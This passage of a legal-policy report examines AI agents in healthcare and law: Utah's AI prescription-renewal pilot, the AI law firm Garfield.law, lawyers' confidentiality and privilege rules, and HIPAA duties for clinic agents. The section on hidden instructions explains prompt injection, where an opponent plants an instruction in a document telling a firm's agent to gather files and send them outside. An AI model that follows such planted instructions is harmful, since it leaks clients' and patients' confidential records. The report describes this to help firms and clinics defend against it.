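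The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answered the case for stopping the pilot immediately, but not the board's main worry, which was about the later phases. The board is advisory and could not compel the state to act. It has since set up a working group that meets with the office.

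A March analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* credited Utah with meaningful guardrails but found little evidence from before launch and unresolved questions about accountability, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

The pilot's original term ran out in late October 2026. The office can extend it only by a new decision, according to its FAQ, which lists no extension. The programme has grown, and the state's slides mention about 40 new proposals. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health's can issue first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's three stages: review before prescriptions are issued for 100 patients, daily review after they are issued for 500, then review of a weekly sample. Daily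 review suits a new prescription much better than monthly review, because a doctor can still reach the patient within a day or so of a mistake.

### The federal bill

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law, which lets pharmacists dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer them. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether an AI tool can meet that requirement, and whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Utah addresses the first question by putting a physician's name on the prescription, but this is less convincing if the physician has never seen the case. The issue may stay theoretical for now, because the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

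H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would answer Gerke's first question. It would let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner if a state had authorised the system to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it. Schweikert's 2023 version also lapsed at the end of its Congress.

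### Garfield.law

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield.law, the first firm in England and Wales to deliver its services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its system reads the invoice, writes a reminder and then a formal demand, and prepares the small claims court documents up to the trial.

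The SRA authorised the firm, not the software, so its ordinary rules apply. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, including co-founder Philip Young, a former litigator at a large commercial firm. Garfield must also carry the same compulsory insurance as other firms, which for a company is at least £3 million a claim. The client must approve each step before the system takes it, and the system may not propose case law. The case law restriction has little effect here because most small debt claims depend on an invoice and whether the customer paid it.

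Client approval is a different safeguard from professional review. A client knows whether the customer paid and whether a lawsuit is worth losing the customer for. But if the system names Smith Plumbing as the defendant when the contract was with Smith Plumbing Ltd, the client will probably approve the claim without noticing, while a solicitor would be much more likely to catch the mistake. Young planned to check every output at first and only a sample later, so Garfield's clients could end up in a similar position to Doctronic's patients in phase three.

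American courts have mostly relaxed rules other than the duty to supervise. Arizona's Supreme Court lets people who are not lawyers own law firms, and in 2025 it licensed Eudia Counsel, which combines AI with human lawyers. Lawyers at these firms still have a duty to supervise. In California, a firm on Garfield's model would also have to deal with the state's new ban on delegating the practice of law to AI.

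| | Doctronic | Garfield.law | H.R. 238 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Renewals of listed drugs | Debts up to £10,000; no case law | Any drug for which a state and the FDA allow it |
| Review | All in advance, then all afterwards, then 5 to 10 per cent | Client approves each step; solicitors check all, with sampling planned | The bill sets none |
| Named person | A physician, partly shielded from discipline | Solicitors, fully subject to discipline | None required |
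| Insurance | Malpractice cover or self-insurance | The same compulsory cover as other firms | None required |

Garfield's arrangement is better for responsibility because the SRA waived no rules, but Utah's is better for evidence because the state publishes the agreement, including its review stages, and requires monthly reports. H.R. 238 would leave almost everything in the table to the states and the FDA.

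### Access against protection

The case for these schemes is that many people get no professional help. Utah's memo cites an estimate that 22 per cent of the state's adults have no primary care provider. It also links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year nationally. That figure covers every reason for missing medication, including cost and side effects, and faster renewals can address only some of them. In England, a business owed £800 will rarely hire a solicitor, because the winner of a small claim usually cannot recover legal fees. Garfield charged £2 for a reminder letter when it launched.

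The memo also argues that ordinary practice is less careful than the medical board implies. Clinicians often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill from their own records. This is a strong point, because the physician who approved forty refills at once asked none of those patients about side effects, while Doctronic's system would have asked them all.

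But the memo concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. A patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel well and answer every question correctly. The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record or a free video visit, but it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of them and record the reason when a patient declines. The AMA's John Whyte said in Fortune (2026) that even a small error rate can do real harm when a system handles enough patients.

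In law, the protection argument is partly about the person being pursued for money, who never agreed to the use of an agent. When demands cost £2, businesses will send more of them, including to people who do not owe the money. A defendant who ignores the court papers can lose without a hearing, and the client's approval does not protect that defendant.

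## What client information may a lawyer's agent read, keep and send?

Garfield.law's system needs little more than an invoice, but the law firm's agent in the earlier example can open every client's emails, calendar entries and files. Model Rule 1.6 protects almost everything in them. The rule's limits on disclosure and its duty to guard against leaks both matter as soon as the agent opens a file.

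### When the agent opens a file

An agent's scaffolding may run on a lawyer's laptop, but the model usually runs on its provider's servers. The scaffolding then has to send a file's text to those servers before the model can use it, so client files may leave the firm even if the lawyer never uploads anything.

A federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled on such a setup in *Airbnb v. Tillman* on December 2, 2026. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case, let an AI workspace open a folder that held Airbnb's confidential documents. A protective order from the court limited what each side could do with the other's documents. Anyone who intended to "submit" such documents to an AI tool first had to certify in writing that the tool was secure, that unauthorised people could not get in,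 and that the documents could be deleted. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files never left his own drive.

The judge found that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and awarded Airbnb its expenses for the sanctions motion, but she refused to ban AI from the whole case.

The ruling interprets one protective order, not Rule 1.6, but a disciplinary body would probably also reject the defense "I only gave it access." The ruling is a weaker guide to files that an agent could open but never did, because Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. A firm would be wise to assume that those files count as disclosed too.

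Lawyers can protect client information by giving an agent access to less of it. The State Bar of California tells them to evaluate and limit what an agent can reach. To reschedule a witness interview, for example, an agent needs only a calendar and the court's deadlines in that case. If the calendar lists the client only as "unavailable", the agent can't tell the opposing lawyer that the client is in the hospital.

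### What the provider receives and keeps

A firm often buys its agent from a vendor that rents the model from a second company, which may rent servers from a third. Each company may hold a copy of what the agent read. Under California's guidance, a lawyer should take reasonable steps to learn how the product collects, uses, stores and discloses information, and may not rely on general marketing assurances alone. That can mean reading the terms of use or asking a security expert. Using some products counts as accepting their terms, so a lawyer may have agreed to them without seeing them.

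The best-known risk is that a provider could train a model on a client's documents, and some of their content could then appear in an answer to another user. Storage gets less attention but can be harder to check. Tillman could promise to erase his own folder, but admitted that he "cannot independently certify" what the provider kept in its backups. A lawyer who faces a similar clause needs the provider's written commitment on deletion before signing.

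Other courts have written similar conditions into protective orders. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, another Kansas case, the court's first order allowed only secure and private tools, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The order restricted any training to that lawsuit and required the parties to delete confidential information afterwards, including information they had used for training. The last condition is very hard to meet because nobody can reliably remove one document from a model trained on it, so the practical answer is to avoid training on the documents at all.

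In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado employment case, one side proposed allowing AI in "a secure, closed-circuit environment". Kirkland & Ellis (2026) reports that the judge rejected that wording because it covered unauthorised access but not the separate risks of widely available platforms. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) says the judge's own version lets a party put confidential material into an AI platform only if a contract bars the provider from training on it or disclosing it. Orders like this protect the opponent's documents as well as the client's, and a firm's agent is likely to find both in the same folder.

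The firm's own log of what the agent read and sent can contain the same secrets as the client files, so the firm has to restrict who can read the log and decide when to delete it.

### Consent, access or risk?

Early guidance relied heavily on the client's consent. Under ABA Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer needs informed consent before putting client information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. *Legal ethics in the AI era* (Black, 2024) covers the New York City Bar Association's opinion of August 7, 2024, which likewise separates closed systems from tools that share users' inputs. British Columbia's guidelines go further and require informed consent even for a tool that never uploads client information, according to CBA National's *Using AI to summarize client meetings*.

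Consent works poorly for an agent that can access all of a firm's files. One client's consent does not cover another client's files, so the firm would need consent from every client. Few clients can judge a provider's backup policy better than their lawyer can. According to an early report covered by Legal Dive, a lawyer must take precautions with the tool whether or not the client has agreed to its use.

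California's SB 574 instead bases its rule on who can access the information. Under the signed text on GovBuddy, a lawyer may not enter confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system unless access to it is restricted to the lawyer and people the lawyer has authorised, who must be under a duty to keep it confidential. The clause doesn't depend on whether a product is public, although GovBuddy's summary describes it as a ban on using a "public AI system". A widely sold product can meet the requirement if the contract imposes that duty on the vendor and its subcontractors. Paying for a subscription isn't enough if the provider's staff can read inputs without owing any duty of confidentiality.

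The clause has no exception for client consent, and it does not excuse a lawyer who made reasonable efforts, although the statute's duty to verify AI output requires only "reasonable steps". The definition of personal identifying information includes the addresses and phone numbers of parties, witnesses and court staff. The words "other nonpublic" suggest that legislators had private details in mind, but the definition makes no exception for an address anyone could look up.

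After *Tillman*, a lawyer whose agent fetches a file seems to have only a weak argument that the agent "entered" the file and the lawyer did not. *Tillman* is a Kansas ruling, however, and does not bind California's courts.

The State Bar of California has proposed a third test in a comment that would define "reveal" in the state's Rule 1.6. A lawyer would reveal information by exposing it to a technological system if doing so creates a substantial risk that someone will use the information in a way that conflicts with the duty of confidentiality. The lawyer would have to consider whether the system keeps the data or trains on it, how secure the system is, and whether outsiders could access the data.

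Under that definition, a lawyer could breach the rule even if no human ever read the information. However, putting a file into a well-secured system would not count as revealing it, so the lawyer would not need consent. The wording is still a proposal and may change.

| Text | The question about the system | Does informed consent help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Does it learn from what users enter? | Yes |
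| California's 2026 guidance | Does it pose material risks to confidentiality or security? | Yes |
| SB 574 | Can anyone reach the input without the lawyer's authority and a duty of confidentiality? | The clause has no such exception |
| Proposed comment on "reveal" | Does exposure create a substantial risk of misuse? | Yes, under Rule 1.6 itself |

From January, a California lawyer will have to meet the statute's test whatever the client has agreed to. That test is also the easiest of the four to apply, because a lawyer can settle most of it with a good contract.

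### From one client's work into another's

Lawyers in a firm may ordinarily share client information with each other, so an agent does not breach Rule 1.6 just by reading two clients' files. It breaches the rule when it uses one client's information in work for another. Suppose the agent helped one landlord settle with a tenant for $40,000, then drafts an offer for another landlord. If the draft mentions the first settlement as a benchmark and the firm sends it, the firm has revealed the first client's information.

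The State Bar of California asks for monitoring and access controls to prevent leaks of client information. The most reliable control is a separate workspace for each matter, with no shared memory, which also helps a firm that has to screen a lawyer from a case. However, this prevents an agent from reusing the best clause from an old contract, which firms find useful. A lawyer can keep much of that benefit by building a library of clauses with the clients' details removed.

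### What the agent may send

Under California's guidance, a lawyer must not set up an agent so that it can send client information outside the firm on its own "without appropriate safeguards and human review". The rule covers messages, court filings and data transfers. It requires both safeguards and human review, so a filter that blocks Social Security numbers is not enough by itself. Because the rule applies to how the agent is set up, a firm can depart from the guidance before any information leaks.

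The rule's wording is awkward because the agent transfers data to the model's provider every time it reads a file, and nobody could review each transfer. The rule makes more sense if it covers only what the agent sends to other people and services, and the guidance on choosing a product covers transfers to the provider.

An agent can disclose client information through a web search, which is easy to overlook because people at the firm wouldn't think of a search as sending a message. If the agent looks up "Smith Plumbing insolvency" while working on a confidential rescue plan, it reveals something about the client to the search company. A firm can limit the agent to legal databases under contract or have a lawyer approve searches that name a client.

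A client who hires a lawyer has clearly authorised the lawyer to offer a new interview date, but usually not to explain that the client is having surgery. Whoever reviews the message therefore has to check what it discloses as well as whether it is correct.

### Hidden instructions in a document

A model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it can confuse the two. Someone who wants a firm's secrets can hide an instruction in a document, for instance to collect certain files and send them to an outside address, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers have made models better at resisting it, but no one can guarantee that a model always will.

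The attack works only if the agent can read outside material, open confidential files and send information out. A law firm's agent often does all three, and much of what it reads comes from opponents, who have an interest in the firm's files. Removing any one of these abilities stops the leak. For example, an agent that reviews an opponent's documents can work without outgoing mail, web access or other clients' files.

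A firm that falls for such an attack has not necessarily broken Rule 1.6, which requires only reasonable efforts. But a firm that had taken none of these precautions would have trouble calling its efforts reasonable, because the risk is widely known and the precautions are a small burden compared with the harm.

### Agents that record meetings

An agent that joins a video call creates a new confidential record. The New York City Bar Association first addressed this in December 2025, in Opinion 2025-6 on conversations with clients. According to Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, a lawyer must get the client's consent whenever an AI system records a call, even if the system deletes the audio after transcribing it. Ordinary handwritten notes are different, because people change how they speak when they know someone is making a word-for-word record. The ethics committee based the duty on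 loyalty and the rule against deception, so the duty applies even where the law lets one party secretly record a call.

Lawyers must also check the transcript or summary before relying on it, and decide how long to keep the recording. A recording can later prove what advice the client received, but it also preserves careless remarks. Some states regulate voiceprints, which transcription tools use to tell speakers apart.

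The lawyer has much less control if the client brings the recorder. The lawyer can ask the client to switch it off, warn that recording may endanger privilege, or agree with the client in advance that the client's AI record will not be decisive against the lawyer unless the client promptly shares it for review. The committee considered none of these a complete solution.

Recording a client conversation can be a bad idea even with consent. *Ethical ramifications of using AI in attorney-client conversations* (Diaz and Forbes, 2026) notes that lawyers were generally advised against recording clients long before AI. 2Civility, an Illinois site on lawyers' professionalism, warns that lawyers who are being recorded may stop thinking aloud or admitting weaknesses in a case, and that clients may hold back details that matter.

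The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (August 5, 2026) covers calls with people who are not clients. Lawyers may record these calls with permission, but the association cautioned that this does not mean they should, according to Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*. A witness's permission does not protect the client, because the lawyer's questions may reveal the client's strategy. The lawyer must still vet the recording tool as carefully as for a client call.

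An agent can also disclose client information after a call, because many meeting tools can email a summary to everyone on the invitation. If a lawyer and client stay on the line after the opposing side leaves, the agent may send the opponent an account of their private conversation. The firm should switch off automatic distribution before the first meeting.

### A client's own chats with AI

Privilege is narrower than the confidentiality rule, Rule 1.6. It covers only communications that client and lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice and kept confidential. If a client agrees to share a document with an outsider, Rule 1.6 permits the disclosure, but sharing it may waive the privilege.

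In February 2026, a federal court in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that privilege did not cover a person's conversations with a public AI service (Rakoff, 2026). The court believed this was the first ruling in the country on the question. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, an executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target, Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. He later shared them with his lawyers, who had not asked for them. FBI agents seized the documents around the time of his arrest.

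Rakoff gave three reasons why the documents were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, so they were not communications between client and lawyer. They were not confidential, because the privacy policy let Anthropic train on what users typed and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. And Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, though Rakoff thought this was perhaps a closer question. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. If Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers told him, he had waived privilege in that information.

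The first reason was enough to decide the case. The second is more worrying for law firms, because email and storage companies also reserve the right to disclose data to the authorities. Black (2026), in *NYC Bar provides roadmap for navigating AI privilege issues*, reports that a New York City Bar task force urged judges not to treat a provider's general terms as decisive, since that could upset settled practice on cloud services. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, object that under the ruling a defendant would lose privilege by using an AI translator. That is a good objection to the second reason but a weaker one to the first, because a translated message is still addressed to the lawyer.

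Rakoff also refused to treat the documents as work product, a separate category that protects material prepared for litigation. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them, and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. Most of the other rulings from the first half of 2026 granted work product protection.

| Case (2026) | Court | Who used the AI | Work product? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, February 10 | Federal, Michigan | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
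| *Heppner*, February 17 | Federal, New York | A defendant, without his lawyers' direction | No |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, March 30 | Federal, Colorado | The plaintiff | Yes, but the plaintiff had to name the tool |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, June 3 | Texas Business Court | A non-lawyer on the side of a represented company | Yes, except for some pages |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, June 4 | New York state court | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes |
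| *Shealy v. Seaside*, June 16 | Massachusetts state court | The plaintiff's romantic partner | No |

The courts that protected the chats mostly relied on work product being harder to waive than privilege. Disclosure to almost any outsider can waive privilege, but a party usually waives work product only by disclosing it to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports that the *Warner* court reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so typing into one discloses nothing to an opponent. Because these rulings mostly concern work product, they leave *Heppner* largely intact on privilege.

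Courts disagree about work product, partly because their rules differ. Texas protects material prepared "by or for a party", while Rakoff read the federal doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Texas judge said both that he disagreed with *Heppner* and that Texas law sets a different standard. Lee and colleagues called *Heppner* the "lone outlier" on June 19, but Costello and Tierney (2026) report in *Client AI use can sink work product protection* that the Massachusetts court had ordered a plaintiff to hand over his partner's ChatGPT documents three days earlier.

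Even a party that wins may have to disclose what it put into the tool. In *Tate*, the judge read the chats privately, then ordered the company to produce the pages that were not work product and to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT.

### When the lawyer directs the agent

None of those cases concerned an agent that a law firm runs for itself. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists lawyers' own use of AI and the use of non-public tools among the questions *Heppner* left open. Such a firm should be in a much stronger position than Heppner. When a lawyer tells the agent to analyse a lawsuit, the result is material that counsel prepared, and a good contract with the provider removes most of the confidentiality objection.

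Rakoff also suggested that a client's use of AI might be treated differently if a lawyer had directed it, because Claude "might arguably" then have functioned like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. The comparison comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which extended privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* calls the remark an invitation, but it is tentative, because no lawyer had directed Heppner and the court did not have to decide the point. A lawyer who wants to rely on it should choose the tool and give the direction in writing before the client starts.

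For other clients, the New York City Bar task force recommends that engagement letters address AI explicitly and that lawyers warn clients that a consumer chatbot is no substitute for talking to their lawyer. Black notes that the task force also cautions against using "share" buttons, because they can put a conversation at a public web address.

An agent can also endanger privilege by sending a privileged memo to the wrong person. In federal court, a mistaken disclosure does not waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. A firm has a fair argument under that rule if its lawyer approved the email but missed the attachment, and a much weaker one if it let the agent choose and send attachments without review.

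## What does health privacy law require before an agent opens patient records?

A law firm needs a good contract with the agent's vendor, and sometimes the client's consent, before the agent opens a file. A clinic also needs a contract but rarely needs the patient's consent, because HIPAA lets healthcare providers use records for ordinary care and billing without asking. HIPAA mainly restricts who handles the records, for what purpose, and how much they see.

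### Does HIPAA cover the clinic and its vendor?

HIPAA covers a health care provider only if it sends health information electronically for certain standard transactions, such as billing an insurer. Nearly every clinic does this, but a therapist who takes only cash and never files an electronic claim may fall outside HIPAA. State privacy law still applies to that therapist.

The company that supplies the agent is usually a business associate, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines as a "person" that handles protected health information on a provider's behalf. "Person" includes companies but not software, so the agent itself cannot be a business associate. Business associates must follow their contracts and are also directly liable under parts of HIPAA, according to the Office for Civil Rights (2017), the office in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that enforces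 the law.

A vendor can be a business associate even if it never looks at the records. Under HHS's 2016 guidance on cloud computing, a company that stores encrypted records is a business associate even if it has no key. Companies that merely carry information, such as the postal service or an internet provider, are exempt, but a model provider that receives a patient's message and drafts an answer does much more than carry it. If the vendor rents its model from a second company, that company is normally a business associate too.

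A clinic could avoid all this by running a freely downloadable model on its own servers, where no outside company can reach the records. It would then have to handle all the security itself.

### What the contract must contain

The clinic needs a contract with the vendor before the agent opens any patient records. A physician who pastes a patient's history into a chatbot without such a contract has probably violated HIPAA, even if nobody at the chatbot company reads the history. The regulations list what the contract must contain, and several of the required terms raise new questions when applied to agents.

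| Required term | What to settle for an agent |
| --- | --- |
| The uses and disclosures the vendor may make | Whether the vendor may train on records or de-identify them |
| Safeguards | Whether they protect the agent's prompts, logs and memory as well as the record |
| Reports of breaches and unauthorised uses | How fast the vendor reports a message that went to the wrong patient |
| The same restrictions for subcontractors | Whether the model provider has agreed to them |
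| Help when patients ask to see or correct their records | Whether the vendor can find and correct the copies it holds |
| Return or destruction of records at the end, if feasible | What happens to backups and to any model the vendor trained |

The contract generally can't let the vendor do anything with the records that HIPAA would forbid the clinic to do. Narrow exceptions allow the vendor to use the records for its own management and to combine several clients' data to compare their operations.

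HHS has just revised HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which governs who may use and disclose patient records. The revision takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Providers then have 180 days to comply, and longer to update some existing vendor contracts, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026).

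### What may the agent do with a record?

A clinic doesn't need a patient's written permission to use records for treatment, payment or "health care operations", a broad category that includes quality reviews and staff training. Most of the agent's work fits one of these purposes. Drafting a visit note or queuing a refill counts as treatment, and preparing an insurance claim counts as payment.

Permission to use patient records for one purpose doesn't cover every other purpose. If a supplement company pays a clinic to have the clinic's agent recommend a product to patients who report dizziness, the recommendation is paid marketing. The clinic would need each patient's written authorisation, even though the agent already has the records lawfully.

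The revised rule adds a permission for providers to disclose information without authorisation to social services agencies and community organisations to coordinate an individual patient's care (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). Agents could use this permission heavily. In Gayed's example, a diabetic patient keeps missing appointments because of a housing problem, and the insurer's care manager needs to talk to the housing agency. An agent could write an email to the agency in seconds, but it could also attach the patient's whole chart, which HIPAA generally wouldn't protect once the agency had it. The clinic should decide beforehand which facts such an email may include, probably allowing the missed appointments but not a psychiatric history.

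### The minimum necessary rule

Even for a permitted purpose, a provider must take reasonable steps to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum necessary for that purpose, according to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. The regulatory text reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* applies the same duty to business associates.

The minimum necessary rule has several exceptions, and the one for treatment matters most to clinics. The rule does not apply when a health care provider requests or receives records for treatment. If a hospital's emergency department asks for the dizzy patient's chart, the clinic can send all of it without working out which pages the hospital needs.

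The treatment exception covers only disclosures and requests. HHS's *FAQ 208* describes it as covering exchanges between providers, and treats uses inside a clinic separately. When the clinic's own agent reads a chart to draft a reply, it is using the chart, so the minimum necessary rule applies. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the clinic also discloses the chart to the vendor. The exception does not cover that disclosure either, because a software vendor is not a health care provider.

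HHS requires a clinic to identify which people or classes of people need to use patient information, what kinds of information they need, and under what conditions. It does not require a review of each use. A hospital may give doctors and nurses access to whole records as needed, but its policies must say so explicitly and include a justification.

Standing access to the whole record system fits badly into this scheme. The jobs of a receptionist, a billing clerk and a nurse each give a clinic some basis for deciding which records they need. An agent may do parts of all three jobs in a morning, so a clinic that sets its access once will tend to grant everything that any of them might require. HHS's scheme also implicitly relies on people being slow. A nurse with access to 20,000 charts may open 30 in a day, and a colleague may ask why she is reading her neighbour's. An agent can search all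 20,000 in a morning, with no colleague there to question it.

The clinical argument for broad access is that an agent may give worse advice if it can't see the whole record. For example, a drug that another specialist prescribed two years ago may explain a patient's dizziness. NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises HHS on health data, recommended keeping the treatment exception unchanged. It also asked HHS for specific examples of when using or disclosing an entire record is legitimate. Such examples would help clinics now, because the main HHS guidance dates from 2002 and 2003 and was written for human users of records.

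In 2021, HHS proposed exempting some care coordination for individual patients from the minimum necessary rule. A clinic that plans to use an agent for that work should first check the wording of the revised rule.

### One refill, with access narrowed by task

Suppose the clinic has 20,000 patients and handles 40 refill requests a day. One is the dizzy patient's request for more blood pressure tablets. With standing access, the agent could open any part of any chart to deal with it. The clinic could narrow that access in five steps:

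1. Her message opens a refill task, and the software issues the agent a temporary credential that works only for her chart.
2. The credential covers her current medicines, allergies, recent blood pressure readings, latest kidney test, last visit note and recent messages. It does not cover therapy notes, old test results for unrelated conditions or billing.
3. The agent finds the dizziness in her message. The clinic's instructions treat a new symptom as a reason to stop, so the agent prepares a summary for a physician and doesn't write to her about the cause.
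4. If the agent needs something outside the list, such as a cardiologist's letter, it has to request it and give a reason. The software logs the request, and a staff member approves or refuses it.
5. The credential expires when the physician decides on the refill.

Many record systems can already do much of this. A common technical standard, SMART on FHIR, lets an application request one patient's medicines and test results without the rest of the chart.

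The agent now opens parts of about 40 charts a day for refills and can't reach the other 19,960. It can still make a mistake about any of the 40, but if a hidden instruction in a patient's message makes it send records out, the attacker gets part of one chart instead of all the charts in the system. The clinic also has a written reason for each category of information, which is most of what HHS asks for.

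Deciding what to put on the list in the second step is difficult. If the list omits the cardiologist's letter and nobody asks for the letter, narrow access may hide the cause of the dizziness. The clinic could test the list on a few hundred past refills and have a physician mark what was missing.

### Can the vendor train on the records?

A vendor may use patient records only as its contract and HIPAA allow. Using them to improve the clinic's own copy of the agent can plausibly count as part of the clinic's operations. Training a general product that the vendor sells to other customers is much harder to justify, because it mainly serves the vendor's business. Some vendors rely on the exception for their own management and administration, but that argument is weak if the result is a commercial model. If the clinic gets a discount in return for the records, the clinic may be selling them, which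 requires authorisation from each patient.

The usual way around these limits is to de-identify the records, because HIPAA does not protect properly de-identified data. The vendor still needs the clinic's permission to do this. HIPAA accepts two methods. In the first, a qualified expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The second, called the safe harbor, requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and most dates more exact than a year, and it also requires that the clinic not know of any way the remaining data could identify a patient.

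The safe harbor suits tables better than the material an ambient scribe collects. Its list of identifiers includes voiceprints, so raw audio of a visit is unlikely to qualify. Free text is also difficult, because a program can delete every name and date from a note and still leave details that could identify the patient, such as "injured when the town's only bakery burned down".

It can be hard for a patient to challenge this kind of data sharing in court. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a patient sued the University of Chicago and Google over records the university had given Google for research on predictive software. He argued that the notes and time stamps left in the records could be used to identify people. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because he had not shown that Google had identified anyone or that he had suffered a concrete injury.

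### Substance-use treatment

Stricter federal rules, known as Part 2, cover records from federally assisted programmes that treat addiction. HHS revised them on February 8, 2024, according to McAfee & Taft's *New 2024 rules require providers to update HIPAA privacy policies and notices*. A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and operations, and a clinic that receives records under that consent can mostly handle them like its other records.

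The most important difference is that nobody may use these records against the patient in a civil or criminal case without the patient's specific consent or a court order. HIPAA sometimes lets a provider answer a subpoena that no judge has signed.

Suppose the clinic's agent also answers requests for records, and a lawyer in a custody case sends a subpoena for the dizzy patient's chart. An agent that has learned only HIPAA's rules might include a letter from her alcohol treatment programme. The clinic therefore needs to label such records when they arrive, because the agent may not be able to tell from a letter's text which rules protect it. A sensible default is for the agent to send every legal request to a person.

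### Chatbots that HIPAA does not reach

If the patient asks a consumer chatbot about her dizziness and uploads her test results, HIPAA generally doesn't apply to the chatbot company, because the company is working for her, not for a provider. The same company can be a business associate when it sells a similar product to her clinic.

The revised Privacy Rule makes this division more explicit by distinguishing apps that mainly serve the individual from products that act for a health care organisation, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). Patients will be able to have their electronic records sent to apps that mainly serve them, so more records will end up outside HIPAA at the patient's request.

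Those records still have some protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule covers many health apps. In 2023 the discount drug service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the commission accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers. Some states, such as Washington, also have health privacy laws that cover consumer companies. But a patient could easily assume that a chatbot is bound by the same confidentiality rules as her doctor, and a clinic that recommends one should tell her that those rules may not apply.

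In December 2025, HHS proposed clarifying that its rules against "information blocking" (unreasonable interference with access to electronic records) cover access by autonomous AI. It finalised other parts of the proposal in October 2026 but postponed the information-blocking changes, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026).

### After a breach

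Suppose the agent sends one patient's test results to another patient. HIPAA presumes this is a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The clinic has to consider how sensitive the results were, who received them, whether that person looked at them, and how far the clinic has reduced the risk. The clinic may have a decent case if the recipient confirms deleting the message unread, but probably not if the recipient is the first patient's employer.

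The clinic must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the clinic must also tell HHS within the same period. Smaller breaches go in an annual report. If more than 500 of the affected people live in one state, the clinic must also tell the local news media. IBM put the average cost of a health care breach at $6.64 million, the highest of any industry, according to Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items*.

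The time limit for reporting a breach runs from when the clinic knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. Unlike a lawyer under Rule 5.3(c)(2), a clinic therefore gains nothing by leaving the agent's log unread. If the misdirected message appeared in the log in March, the time limit may run from March, even if nobody opened the log until June.

HIPAA's Security Rule already requires clinics to analyse risks to electronic records, track each user's identity and record activity in their systems. An agent should therefore have its own account. If it uses a physician's login, the log will attribute the agent's actions to the physician, and nobody reviewing it will be able to tell which of them did what.

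In January 2025 HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule that would require encryption and a written technology inventory. HHS said in the proposal that patient information in AI training data and models remains protected when a provider or business associate holds it, and that it expects organisations to include AI tools in their risk analyses. The November 2026 revision concerns the Privacy Rule and does not adopt the security proposal.

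### Can software be the clinic's agent?

Lawyers use "agent" in an older sense, for a person who acts for another and under the other's control. HIPAA uses the word this way in 45 CFR 160.402(c), which makes a provider liable for a civil penalty when its agent violates HIPAA while acting "within the scope of the agency". Agents can include staff and business associates.

Federal regulations used to excuse providers for a business associate's violation if, among other conditions, they had signed a proper contract. HHS removed that exception in 2013. As Cohen Healthcare Law notes, a provider can now be liable for violations by a business associate who is its agent, even with a contract in place.

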